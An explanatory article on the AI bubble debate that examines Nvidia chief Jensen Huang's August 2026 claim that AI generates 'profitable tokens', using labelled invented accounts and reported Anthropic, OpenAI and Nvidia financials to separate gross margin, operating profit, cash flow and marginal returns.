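# Does AI already pay off? Jensen Huang's August 2026 claim and the AI bubble debate

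## Who pays whom in the AI business?

The AI bubble debate is about whether current investment in artificial intelligence will turn a profit. Technology companies are buying specialised chips, and building data centres to house them, at an unprecedented pace, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Much of that money goes to Nvidia, an American company that designs AI chips. In August 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that AI already did useful and profitable work and that more computing power would bring more profit. It is unclear whose profit he meant. A payment for AI passes through several companies, and one can make large profits while the next loses money.

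### From the customer to the chipmaker

Students, banks, software firms and other users of AI pay AI labs, the companies that develop leading models. These include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Some users pay a flat monthly subscription. Others pay by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model reads or produces, so a long report costs more than a one-line answer. Labs have been trying to move customers from free and flat-rate plans to pay-by-use ones, as the economist Luci Ellis notes in Westpac's *AI-carus* (2026). A likely reason is the spread of agents, AI programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the August call with analysts, Huang said an agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the model directly. The lab bears the cost of that extra computing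 under a flat subscription, while the customer pays for it under token pricing.

The lab spends the money mainly on compute, which is computing capacity for AI, mostly specialised chips running in data centres. It needs compute for two jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through the chips, and the lab pays for it before the model has earned anything. Inference runs the finished model to serve users, so its cost rises with every question a customer asks.

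Labs rent most of this capacity from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and from neoclouds, newer and smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public (the "S-1", after the American form) shows these payments in unusual detail. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion between April and June 2026 and spent $5.6 billion of it, or 48 cents of every dollar, on compute, its largest operating expense. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns data centres full of Nvidia chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traced that deal in SpaceX's own prospectus and found that it is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which Anthropic books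 as a cost and SpaceX as revenue.

Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, but much of its rent is fixed for years ahead. Forlini puts Anthropic's total commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven contracts to $630 billion and notes that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that by value. Data centre owners want such commitments because a tenant's signature lets them finance the building, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Across the cloud industry, backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted to pay but companies have not yet earned, had passed $2 trillion by August, by Nvidia's figures.

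The cloud company also pays suppliers of its own. Huang put the price of a data centre that draws one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, at roughly $60 billion. Nvidia estimates that it can collect about $40 billion of that if the centre uses its newest system, Vera Rubin, compared with $18 billion a gigawatt for Hopper, two generations earlier. The rest pays for the building, cooling, power equipment and other companies' hardware. Nvidia in turn pays for memory and other components, but these cost it little relative to its prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, was 75% that quarter.

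In rough terms, 48 cents of a customer's dollar goes to the cloud company. If the cloud company spent all of it on new data centres at Huang's prices, 32 cents would reach Nvidia, which would keep 24 cents after its direct costs. Three companies would then report revenue from the same dollar, for a total of $1.80. Adding up every company's "AI revenue" therefore counts some of the money two or three times.

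Businesses can also buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which take a cut of the sale. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). A lab that counted only its own share as revenue would report less revenue but the same profit.

Timing is a bigger complication. The cloud company buys its chips first and collects rent for years afterwards, so Nvidia is paid long before customers have covered the bill. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in its second quarter, nearly eight times Anthropic's revenue for roughly the same months. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic is only one lab and the hyperscalers also use chips for their own products. Still, much of the money must come from sources other than AI customers. Some is profit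 from the hyperscalers' older businesses, and a growing part comes from lenders and investors. According to the Bank of England, AI companies' investment outgrew their own cash flow in 2025. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that venture capitalists put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such funding is spent on compute.

Nvidia's revenue looks the same whether the money came from AI companies' investors or from their customers. Some investors also do business with the AI companies they fund. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic, rent compute to it, use its models and compete with it.

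### Gross margin, operating loss and cash

Whether a company in this chain is "profitable" depends on which line of its accounts one reads. For example, a hypothetical AI company rents the compute it uses to serve customers but owns the chips it uses to train its models. On the first day of the year, it buys $100 million of those chips, which it expects to last five years.

| Invented accounts, first year | $ million |
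|---|---:|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Direct cost of serving customers | −40 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** |
| Research and training, apart from the chips | −40 |
| Sales, administration and other staff | −15 |
| Depreciation of the chips | −20 |
| **Operating profit** | **−15** |
| Depreciation added back, since no cash left | +20 |
| **Cash from operations** | **5** |
| Capital spending on chips | −100 |
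| **Free cash flow** | **−95** |

The company keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of serving customers, a gross margin of 60%. After all running costs, including research, staff and depreciation, but before interest and tax, it makes an operating loss of $15 million. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending (capex) on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, is minus $95 million. Its chief executive and a critic could therefore both be right if one said that every sale makes money and the other that the company had just used up cash equal to nearly a year's revenue.

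Depreciation explains much of the gap between the operating loss and the negative free cash flow. It spreads an asset's cost over its expected life, here $20 million a year for five years. If the second year is the same except that the company buys no chips, the operating loss is still $15 million, but free cash flow is plus $5 million. If the next three years match the second, both measures total minus $75 million over the five years, because depreciation only changes when the cost is counted.

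The timing depends on a guess about how long the chips will last. If the company had assumed ten years, the yearly charge would have been $10 million and the first year's loss only $5 million, but the company would have had no more cash. If the chips become useless after three years instead of five, the company has to book the remaining $40 million of their cost at once.

When a chipmaker delivers $100 million of chips, it books the full amount as revenue, while its customer records only $20 million of depreciation that year. As long as construction keeps speeding up, profits along the whole chain look better than they will later, when orders level off and depreciation from earlier years continues.

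Anthropic's capital spending is small because it rents its chips, which are on other companies' balance sheets. In the first half of 2026 it had $3.93 billion of cash from operations and $482 million of capital spending, from which Tully calculates free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. It reported a loss of $80 billion for the same six months, but nearly all of that was a paper loss on convertible notes, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares, and no cash left the company. By the end of June Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Those leases will not reduce free cash flow until the rent is due.

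Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's had reached $47 billion by late May 2026, according to Futurum, but its actual revenue for the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion because the early months were much smaller. Return on invested capital is yearly operating profit after tax as a share of the money invested, so a $60 billion data centre that makes $6 billion a year in after-tax operating profit returns 10%.

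### Overpriced shares and surplus data centres

People who warn of an AI bubble may mean that share prices are too high or that companies are building too many data centres. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) distinguished concern about the high prices of AI shares from concern about trillions of dollars of infrastructure, a significant part of it funded by debt.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Are We in an AI Bubble?*, the finance professor Ben Charoenwong says that shares are in a bubble only if their prices exceed what a company's future can realistically deliver, which is much harder to establish than a high price relative to this year's profit. Overinvestment means that companies build more physical capacity than customers will pay enough to use. Ellis doubts that data centres are a speculative bubble, since nobody is building them to resell at a quick profit. But she thinks investors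 could overpay, because a boom that starts from something valuable can still push prices too high.

Overpriced shares and overbuilding can each occur without the other. Suppose every data centre is full and earning well, but investors have priced a chip company as though its sales will double every year for a decade. If sales double for three years and then level off, shareholders lose heavily even though every chip is in use. Now suppose five cloud companies have older businesses that fully justify their share prices, and each builds enough capacity to serve the entire market, hoping to win it. Most of the new buildings never earn back their cost, even though the companies' shares were not overpriced.

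In real markets, share prices and building have moved in opposite directions. Lin Shen, another of the INSEAD Knowledge contributors, recounts that investors immediately sold shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, when it said it would roughly double its capital spending in 2026, to between $175 billion and $185 billion. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that China's STAR 50 index of technology shares had fallen about 40% from its mid-year peak by late October 2026, while four American technology companies were planning to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. This second example is weaker because the falling shares and the planned buildings belonged to different companies in different countries. China also offers a rough example of a glut that came before any crash. In November 2025, FXStreet's *Is this a data center bubble, not an AI bubble?* (2025) relayed Chinese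 industry analysis of more than 13,000 AI computing centres, many of which were built before anyone had found a use for them.

Overbuilding can also be limited to one part of the industry. *Understanding the AI Bubble* describes a scenario, unlikely in its author's view, where companies overbuild training capacity and the collapse scares investors away from sound AI businesses.

Still, the two problems can make each other worse. The Bank of England notes that the hyperscalers' spending is revenue for the makers of chips and other hardware, and that AI share prices rest on forecasts that assume the building will go ahead. If the hyperscalers cut back, Nvidia's earnings would fall, and so would its share price. This may be why analysts at Capital Economics, cited in City AM's *Why the AI boom can't be compared to the dotcom bubble*, suspect that any bubble may lie in earnings more than in valuations.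 A share can look cheap relative to current profits if the boom has inflated those profits.

Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025) describes another kind of bubble, in which everyone can imagine how useful a technology will be but no one has worked out how to make money from it. Huang's claim, if true, would rule out this kind of bubble, but it would not by itself rule out overpriced shares or surplus data centres.

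### The argument before August 2026

AI revenue was rising very fast, but from a much smaller base than spending, and the two camps disagreed over whether it would catch up. In February, when the big cloud companies' capital spending was nearing $700 billion a year, Huang told analysts that "compute is revenues", as Gerut (2026) reported in *What AI bubble?*. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of the year. Early in 2026, Charoenwong thought the market was not obviously a bubble yet, though he worried about suppliers funding their own customers. In July the Bank of England called the earnings forecasts behind AI share prices "highly uncertain" and noted how quickly AI companies were borrowing. Ten days later Ellis asked whether the industry could earn enough to justify what it was building.

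## What did Huang claim in August 2026?

Huang made his claim on 26 August 2026, on a call where he and Kress answered analysts' questions about Nvidia's latest quarter. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at the investment research firm Melius Research, asked him how advances in AI would affect demand. According to Nvidia's transcript, Reitzes had heard that Anthropic and OpenAI were making good progress on AI that improves itself. OpenAI had also said that by the end of the year it might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

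Huang said demand would rise further because he expected every company to run agents around the clock. Nvidia had about 40,000 employees, and he imagined it with 400,000 agents, or even 4 million, working in the background without waiting for anyone to type a request. He thought self-improvement was already happening in a crude form, since an agent can write down after each task how to do it better next time. He added that one could say AI had already reached AGI for many tasks, and he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point".

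Huang said the important thing for the industry was that AI was "now doing productive and useful work" and "generating profitable tokens". More compute, he said, would let companies generate more of those tokens, with "more profit for all of the services". He said this was why everyone was investing so eagerly.

PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (2026), published the same day, interpreted him as proposing to judge AI by whether it does useful work and makes a profit, instead of by how close it has come to AGI. That seems a fair reading. The phrase "all of the services" presumably refers to the companies that sell AI or rent out compute, so he was talking about the profits of labs and cloud companies, not those of their customers.

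In a press release that day, Nvidia (2026) quoted a shorter version of Huang's claim. He said AI's tokens were "productive and profitable", and "Now, compute is revenue." On its own, "compute is revenue" is a weaker claim than his answer to Reitzes, because a data centre that brings in $1 billion a year but costs $1.2 billion a year to own and run adds revenue and still loses money.

### The evidence on the call

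Huang gave Reitzes no figures, but he and Kress had offered their evidence earlier in the call, most of it about Nvidia's customers. Kress said the hyperscalers' revenue growth had sped up and their margins had widened as new chips came into use. Huang called renting out Nvidia's chips by the hour "insanely profitable". If he is right, margins should widen, but the hyperscalers also sell advertising, software and ordinary cloud storage, so their overall margins are weak evidence about AI. Some of their rental income also comes from labs that pay with investors' money, and the hyperscalers have yet to record most of the depreciation on their newest chips.

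Huang said the labs' "margins are fantastic" and that only a shortage of compute held them back. He did not say whether he meant margins before or after research and other running costs. Kress said on the same call that the labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", which is why Nvidia had begun helping them pay for data centres. Both statements can be true, but a lab in that position depends on outside funding to grow that fast.

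Kress also counted nearly 20 young AI companies with annualised revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in the fourth quarter of the previous year. As examples of useful work, she named trading firms that use AI data centres to speed up computerised trading, and drugmakers whose research now takes months instead of years. She also said Samsung had sped up some of the calculations behind printing circuits onto chips by as much as 20 times. She did not say how much money any of these users had made or saved. She said AI tools made Nvidia's own engineers more productive, but did not say by how much. She expected the company's running costs to grow by just over 50% in the fiscal year, partly because staff were using more AI tools.

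The chip shortage was better evidence. Kress said that every cloud company was using all of its Nvidia compute. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue could double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but Nvidia expected to have only enough supply to grow about 70%. Huang said the company had never given investors a forecast a full year ahead. Kress thought the shortage would last at least until the end of fiscal 2028. She also expected the five largest hyperscalers to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

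If buyers are queuing at today's prices, Nvidia could almost certainly sell more chips than it can supply. It is less certain that those buyers could then sell more AI, because the forecasts come from cloud companies and labs that expect users to pay them later. Buyers who fear a shortage may also order more chips than they need.

Nvidia's own revenue for the quarter was $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, and its data-centre business grew by 117%. Operating profit was $63.7 billion, or about 66 cents of every dollar of sales, excluding another $7.8 billion of gains on its shares in other companies. Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, give or take 2%. On 17 November it announced that the actual figure was $115.8 billion. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* that Huang had resigned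 the week before.

AI clearly pays off for Nvidia, but Nvidia's revenue measures its customers' spending rather than their earnings, and some customers had not yet paid. Nvidia's cash from operations fell to $24.1 billion from $50.3 billion the quarter before, mainly because the amount customers owed it rose by $22.3 billion. Kress explained that certain buyers with strong credit ratings had longer to pay for large orders.

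Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. If his customers believed that more compute meant more profit, they would buy more of it from Nvidia. Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in the labs, which gave him a second reason to talk up their prospects. His view is still worth considering, because Nvidia supplies most of the leading labs and cloud companies and probably sees their plans before outsiders do.

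### From "something very different" to "compute is revenue"

Huang had been working towards this argument for nine months. In November 2025, investors feared an AI bubble, and Nvidia's market value had fallen 10% in three weeks, according to *Jensen Huang pours cold water on an AI bubble* (Gerut, 2025). On that month's call with analysts, Huang raised the subject of a bubble before taking any questions and said Nvidia saw "something very different".

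He gave his reasons in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Companies were moving ordinary data processing from general-purpose processors, which no longer improve as quickly as they did, to Nvidia's chips. They were also using generative AI in place of older software to choose search results and advertisements. Meta, which owns Instagram, had credited this change with a rise of more than 5% in how often Instagram users acted on an advertisement. Finally, companies were starting to use agents.

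Only the agents depended on new kinds of sales. Huang said the hyperscalers could pay for the rest entirely from cash flow, because it cut costs or raised sales in already profitable businesses. His defence of the boom therefore rested largely on those older businesses. When Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how much of the coming construction would need financing from suppliers, Huang replied that "our customers' financing is up to them", but by August Nvidia was guaranteeing some of that financing.

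In November, Huang also made a narrower point that later grew into the slogan. A one-gigawatt data centre cannot draw more than one gigawatt, so its owner has more computing to sell if the chips do more work per watt. He said performance per watt translates "absolutely directly to your revenues". At that stage, he was arguing for buying Nvidia's chips instead of a rival's.

By February 2026 investors were worrying about the hyperscalers' cash. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore had warned that capital spending could make these companies' cash flow negative, according to Gizmodo's *'Compute Equals Revenues'*. On the February call, Arya asked Huang whether these customers could keep raising their spending. Huang was confident that their cash flow would grow. He argued in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that companies cannot generate tokens without compute or grow revenue without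 tokens, so "compute equals revenues".

AI companies need computing capacity to earn revenue, but adding capacity does not create demand. Huang also needed to show that customers were waiting, so he pointed to Anthropic. He thought its revenue had grown tenfold in a year and that a lack of capacity was holding it back. He had already said in February that tokens were "productive for customers and profitable for the cloud service providers", but when discussing the labs, he talked about how fast their revenue would grow.

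Gizmodo objected that Nvidia needed the slogan to be true. It cited a survey in which 70% of firms used AI but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity. It also cited OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who had said that AI had not really become part of how large businesses run. The objection was reasonable at the time, but by Huang's account the turning point for agents had come only two or three months earlier, probably too late to show up in the survey. Investors did not seem persuaded either. Gerut reported that Nvidia's shares rose more than 2% after the results and then gave up much of the gain.

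In May Huang put more weight on profit. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he said of the hyperscalers that "compute is revenues, compute is profit". In his closing remarks he extended the claim to the labs, saying that tokens were now profitable and so "model makers are in a race to produce more".

Huang's written statements were more cautious at first. In Nvidia's February press release, he wrote that customers were "racing to invest in AI compute", and in the May release that agents were "generating real value" (Nvidia, 2026). He did not call tokens profitable in a press release until August. He also wrote in August that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", while several were now growing at once. He thereby conceded more about 2025 than he had in November of that year, when he listed eleven fast-growing companies as pioneers of agents.

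Over those nine months, Huang shifted the basis of his argument from the hyperscalers' older businesses to sales of AI itself. He also went from claiming revenue to claiming profit, which is harder to show.

### What "pays off" can mean

People who argue over whether AI pays off often mean different things by it. In an invented example, an insurer pays a lab $1,000 a month for an agent that checks invoices. The agent finds real errors, which saves the insurer $800. The lab spends $400 on compute to run the agent and another $700 on this customer's share of research, training and staff costs. The cloud company that rents chips to the lab earns 4% a year on the cost of its data centre, but its investors wanted 9%.

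| What "AI pays off" can mean | In the invented case | Did Huang tell Reitzes so? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does useful work | Yes, the agent finds real errors | Yes |
| Sales cover the cost of serving users | Yes, $1,000 against $400 | Yes |
| Sales also cover research and overheads | No, $1,000 against $1,100 | No |
| The capital earns an adequate return | No, 4% against 9% | No |
| The buyer gains more than it pays | No, $800 against $1,000 | Not directly |

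Everything Huang said about the present could be true in this case, even though the lab, the cloud company and the insurer all have reason to be disappointed.

Huang's phrase "profitable tokens" most naturally means tokens that sell for more than they cost to produce. That cost excludes research and training, which a lab has to pay for however many tokens it sells. Huang may have meant that the labs were profitable after all their costs, but he did not say so. His prediction of "more profit" does not settle the matter, because it could also mean a smaller loss, such as $8 billion a year instead of $10 billion.

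A lab can turn such a loss into a profit by adding customers. If the lab in the example had twice as many customers like the insurer and spent the same amount on research, training and staff, each customer's share of that spending would fall from $700 to $350, and the lab would make $250 a month on each. If it doubled that spending to keep up with its rivals, it would still lose $100 a month on each.

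Huang did not mention the return on capital to Reitzes, but at the end of the call he said he had heard that data centres now earn back their cost in less than a year.

He came closer to claiming that buyers gain. Calling the work "productive" suggests that it benefits whoever pays for it, and customers who keep paying presumably think it does. But useful work can still be worth less than its price, especially while companies are experimenting. In ITPro's *'Now, compute is revenue'*, Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, drew a less cheerful lesson from the same results. He thought businesses were under growing pressure to show returns on AI and should now worry less about getting chips and more about getting measurable value from them.

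### Average and marginal profit

Huang's claim that more compute would bring more profit is also about the next data centre, which may not be as profitable as existing ones. Economists distinguish average profit (total profit divided by the number of units) from marginal profit (the profit added by one more unit). A company with a high average profit can still lose money by expanding.

Suppose an AI company runs ten identical halls of chips. Each hall costs $60 million a year, including depreciation and electricity, and produces tokens that sell for $100 million. The company then opens two more halls at the same yearly cost.

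| Invented accounts, $ million a year | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten halls | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Twelve halls, all tokens sell at the old price | 1,200 | 720 | 480 |
| Twelve halls, the extra tokens sell at half price | 1,100 | 720 | 380 |
| Twelve halls, all tokens sell 10% cheaper | 1,080 | 720 | 360 |

If the company has been turning customers away, it can sell everything in the new halls at the old price, and profit rises by $80 million, as Huang predicted. If the remaining customers will pay only half price, the new halls bring in $50 million each and cost $60 million each. The company as a whole still keeps 35 cents of every dollar, so its overall margin looks healthy even though the expansion lost $20 million.

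The price cut for everyone is the most misleading case. Each of the twelve halls still makes $30 million, so every token is profitable. Yet total profit is $40 million lower than before the expansion, because the ten old halls now also sell at the lower price. In this example, the expansion reduces profit if the price falls by more than about 7%. So even if Huang is right that AI generates profitable tokens, he could be wrong that more compute would bring more profit.

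A small company could add two halls without changing the market price. But Huang was talking about "all of the services", and Kress expected the largest hyperscalers alone to spend over 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. Expansion on that scale could well push prices down unless demand grows as fast.

Extra compute might also cost more than the compute already in place. Kress warned that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, largely because of the AI boom. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year, and said price increases would take effect at the start of the next one. But newer chips do far more work per dollar. By Nvidia's figures, Vera Rubin produces tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous system. A company that gets such chips first can make large profits at existing prices, but once its competitors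 have them too, it may have to pass much of the saving on to customers.

Labs will use some of the new chips for training, so those chips will not produce tokens for sale. Kress argued that for labs more compute means more intelligence, more users and more revenue. That may be true, but the extra revenue comes only if the better model attracts new customers or existing customers pay more for it. Until then, a hall used for training adds $60 million a year to the lab's costs without increasing its sales.

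The chip shortage is good evidence that demand has not yet run out. While every cloud company's Nvidia chips are busy and customers want more, a data centre that opened now would probably earn about as much as existing ones. But Huang said that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Many of the data centres they were planning in August 2026 will therefore need customers in 2028 or 2029, at whatever price tokens sell for then.

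## Do AI labs make a profit on what they sell?

Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to sell tokens for more than they cost to produce. After research and other running costs, though, Anthropic was only close to breaking even in 2026, and OpenAI was still making large losses. Huang's phrase "profitable tokens" therefore fairly describes the labs' gross margins but not their businesses as a whole.

The best evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October and updated a week later with third-quarter results. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that auditors have checked the prospectus's annual accounts but not its quarterly figures for 2026. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from leaks.

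### Anthropic came close to breaking even

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*). Its operating loss for 2025 was more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

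| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute | −3.4 | −5.6 | −9.8 |
| Left after compute | 1.3 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| All other costs | −3.0 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| **Operating profit** | **−1.7** | **1.0** | **−0.6** |

The quarterly compute figures are estimates based on the first-half total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the quarterly growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly give. The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

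Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate its profit on an average token, because the company does not publish how many tokens it processes or what they cost. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require such figures, much as they require oil producers to report the cost of a barrel. But the table can be used to calculate a minimum gross margin, before other direct costs. Anthropic's total compute, including training, cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. Serving customers accounted for only part of that, so Anthropic kept at least 52 cents of each dollar in the second quarter and 42 cents in the third, before other direct costs.

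The cut that Amazon, Google and Microsoft take for reselling Claude is one of those other costs, although Anthropic counts it as marketing. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these three companies, but Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays them. If they took 20%, which is only a guess, Anthropic would have paid them another 9 cents of each dollar and still kept about a third of its third-quarter revenue. So the tokens were profitable in the narrow sense, probably by a wide margin.

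Anthropic's operating profit depended heavily on the timing of its compute costs relative to its revenue. It typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it cannot adjust the cost quickly when sales differ from its forecasts. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% while compute costs rose 64%, and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% while compute costs rose 77%, and it lost $567 million.

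Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

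The cost of compute is more relevant to Huang's claim that more compute brings more profit. Between the two quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion, so 79 cents of each additional dollar went to compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the adjusted operating margin Anthropic publishes, which leaves out the donation charge and the shares it gives its staff, fell from 19% to 15%. Adjusted profit rose by roughly $0.3 billion, or about 6 cents for each additional dollar of sales. By that measure, more compute did bring more profit, but far less per dollar of sales than Anthropic had been earning.

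The pressure on Anthropic's profit may be temporary, because the company plans to replace short-term compute rentals with its own dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to be cheaper. If long contracts had supplied the same capacity for a third less in the third quarter, for example, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. But some of that capacity was presumably for training, and a lab that trains ever larger models may keep running short of compute.

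Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using up $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Yet it made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. About $2.3 billion of the gap between that loss and the cash brought in comes from staff shares and similar costs that use no cash, and another $1.1 billion from interest on money that investors had put in. The rest presumably reflects depreciation and the timing of payments. Giving staff shares saves cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

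### OpenAI's income statement, line by line

OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026. Later that month, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the totals. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary, lists most of the individual costs.

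| OpenAI in 2025, $ billion | Amount | Left after this line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Cost of serving users (estimate) | −7.5 | 5.6 |
| Research and development | −19.2 | −13.6 |
| Sales and marketing | −5.7 | −19.3 |
| Everything else (remainder) | −1.6 | −20.9 |

OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion to serve users, which Cape Fear Advisors estimated was about 81% of OpenAI's total cost of serving them. That implies a total of roughly $7.5 billion and a gross margin of about 43%, which would make OpenAI's tokens profitable too, on average.

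Spending on research and development turned the profit into a loss. OpenAI spent $1.47 on R&D for every dollar of revenue. More than half of that R&D spending, $10.6 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The accounts do not separate the cost of training finished models from the cost of experiments and researchers' pay.

Zitron put OpenAI's net loss, which includes items outside normal operations, at $38.5 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors put it at $60.4 billion. Either way, much of it comes from a $41.6 billion non-cash charge that OpenAI booked when it converted from a non-profit. The operating loss of $20.9 billion is a better guide to the business. OpenAI had about $25 billion in cash at the end of the year, enough to cover just over one more year of losses on that scale. It then raised $122 billion early in 2026.

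OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but adjusted losses widened and the *Wall Street Journal* judged the company still far from profitable, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So far, OpenAI's growth has not brought the improvement that Anthropic's did.

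SpaceX, which owns the lab that makes the Grok models, went public in June 2026. It had revenue of $18.67 billion and a net loss of $4.94 billion in 2025, according to R&D World. Those totals include rockets and satellite internet, so it is hard to tell from them whether Grok makes money. Anthropic's rent to SpaceX will make it even harder, because it comes to $15 billion a year, or 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. If SpaceX counts that rent as AI revenue, its AI division could report a profit even while Grok loses money.

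### Is training an investment or a running cost?

Defenders of the labs' losses regard training as an investment. A lab builds a model once, much as a studio makes a film, and later sales may cover the cost. Accounting rules make a growing lab look less profitable than this view would suggest, because it has to book most research as an expense immediately instead of spreading the cost over several years, as it would for a data centre. Critics reply that training is a running cost, like electricity, because a lab that stopped training would soon lose its customers to rivals with better models.

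Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training Model A in its first year. In the second year the model brings in $1.5 billion after subtracting the cost of serving users, then nobody wants it any more. That same year the lab spends $3 billion on Model B, which brings in $4.5 billion in the third year. By then the lab is training Model C for $9 billion.

| Invented accounts, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Over the model's life |
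|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | −1.0 | +1.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Model B | 0 | −3.0 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Training of Model C | 0 | 0 | −9.0 | not yet known |
| **Whole company** | **−1.0** | **−1.5** | **−4.5** | |

Models A and B each earn back one and a half times what they cost to train, but the company loses more every year because each new model costs three times as much to train as the last. If the company could spread training costs over each model's life, it would report a profit of $0.5 billion in the second year and $1.5 billion in the third, although it would still have used up $7 billion in cash by the end of the third.

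The lab would make money as soon as the next model cost less than the current one brings in. If Model C cost $4 billion instead of $9 billion, the lab would make $0.5 billion in the third year. If every later model cost $3 billion and brought in $4.5 billion, the lab would make $1.5 billion a year, even if it never stopped training new models.

But a model may not sell as well as the ones in this example. If a rival releases an equally good model at the same time, Model C might bring in only $6 billion. The lab would already have spent $9 billion on it, so it would lose $3 billion. Labs always spend the most on their newest model, so one failure could cancel out the profits from all the earlier ones.

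The critics seem to be right that labs cannot stop releasing new models. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months, and describes a business that has to keep renewing its product and earning back its costs. This doesn't prove that customers would have left without the new models, since many people simply switch to the newest Claude. But Mowshowitz (2026), who is much more favourable to the company, attributes part of its third-quarter slowdown to new Claude models that users disliked and a strong competitor from OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research.

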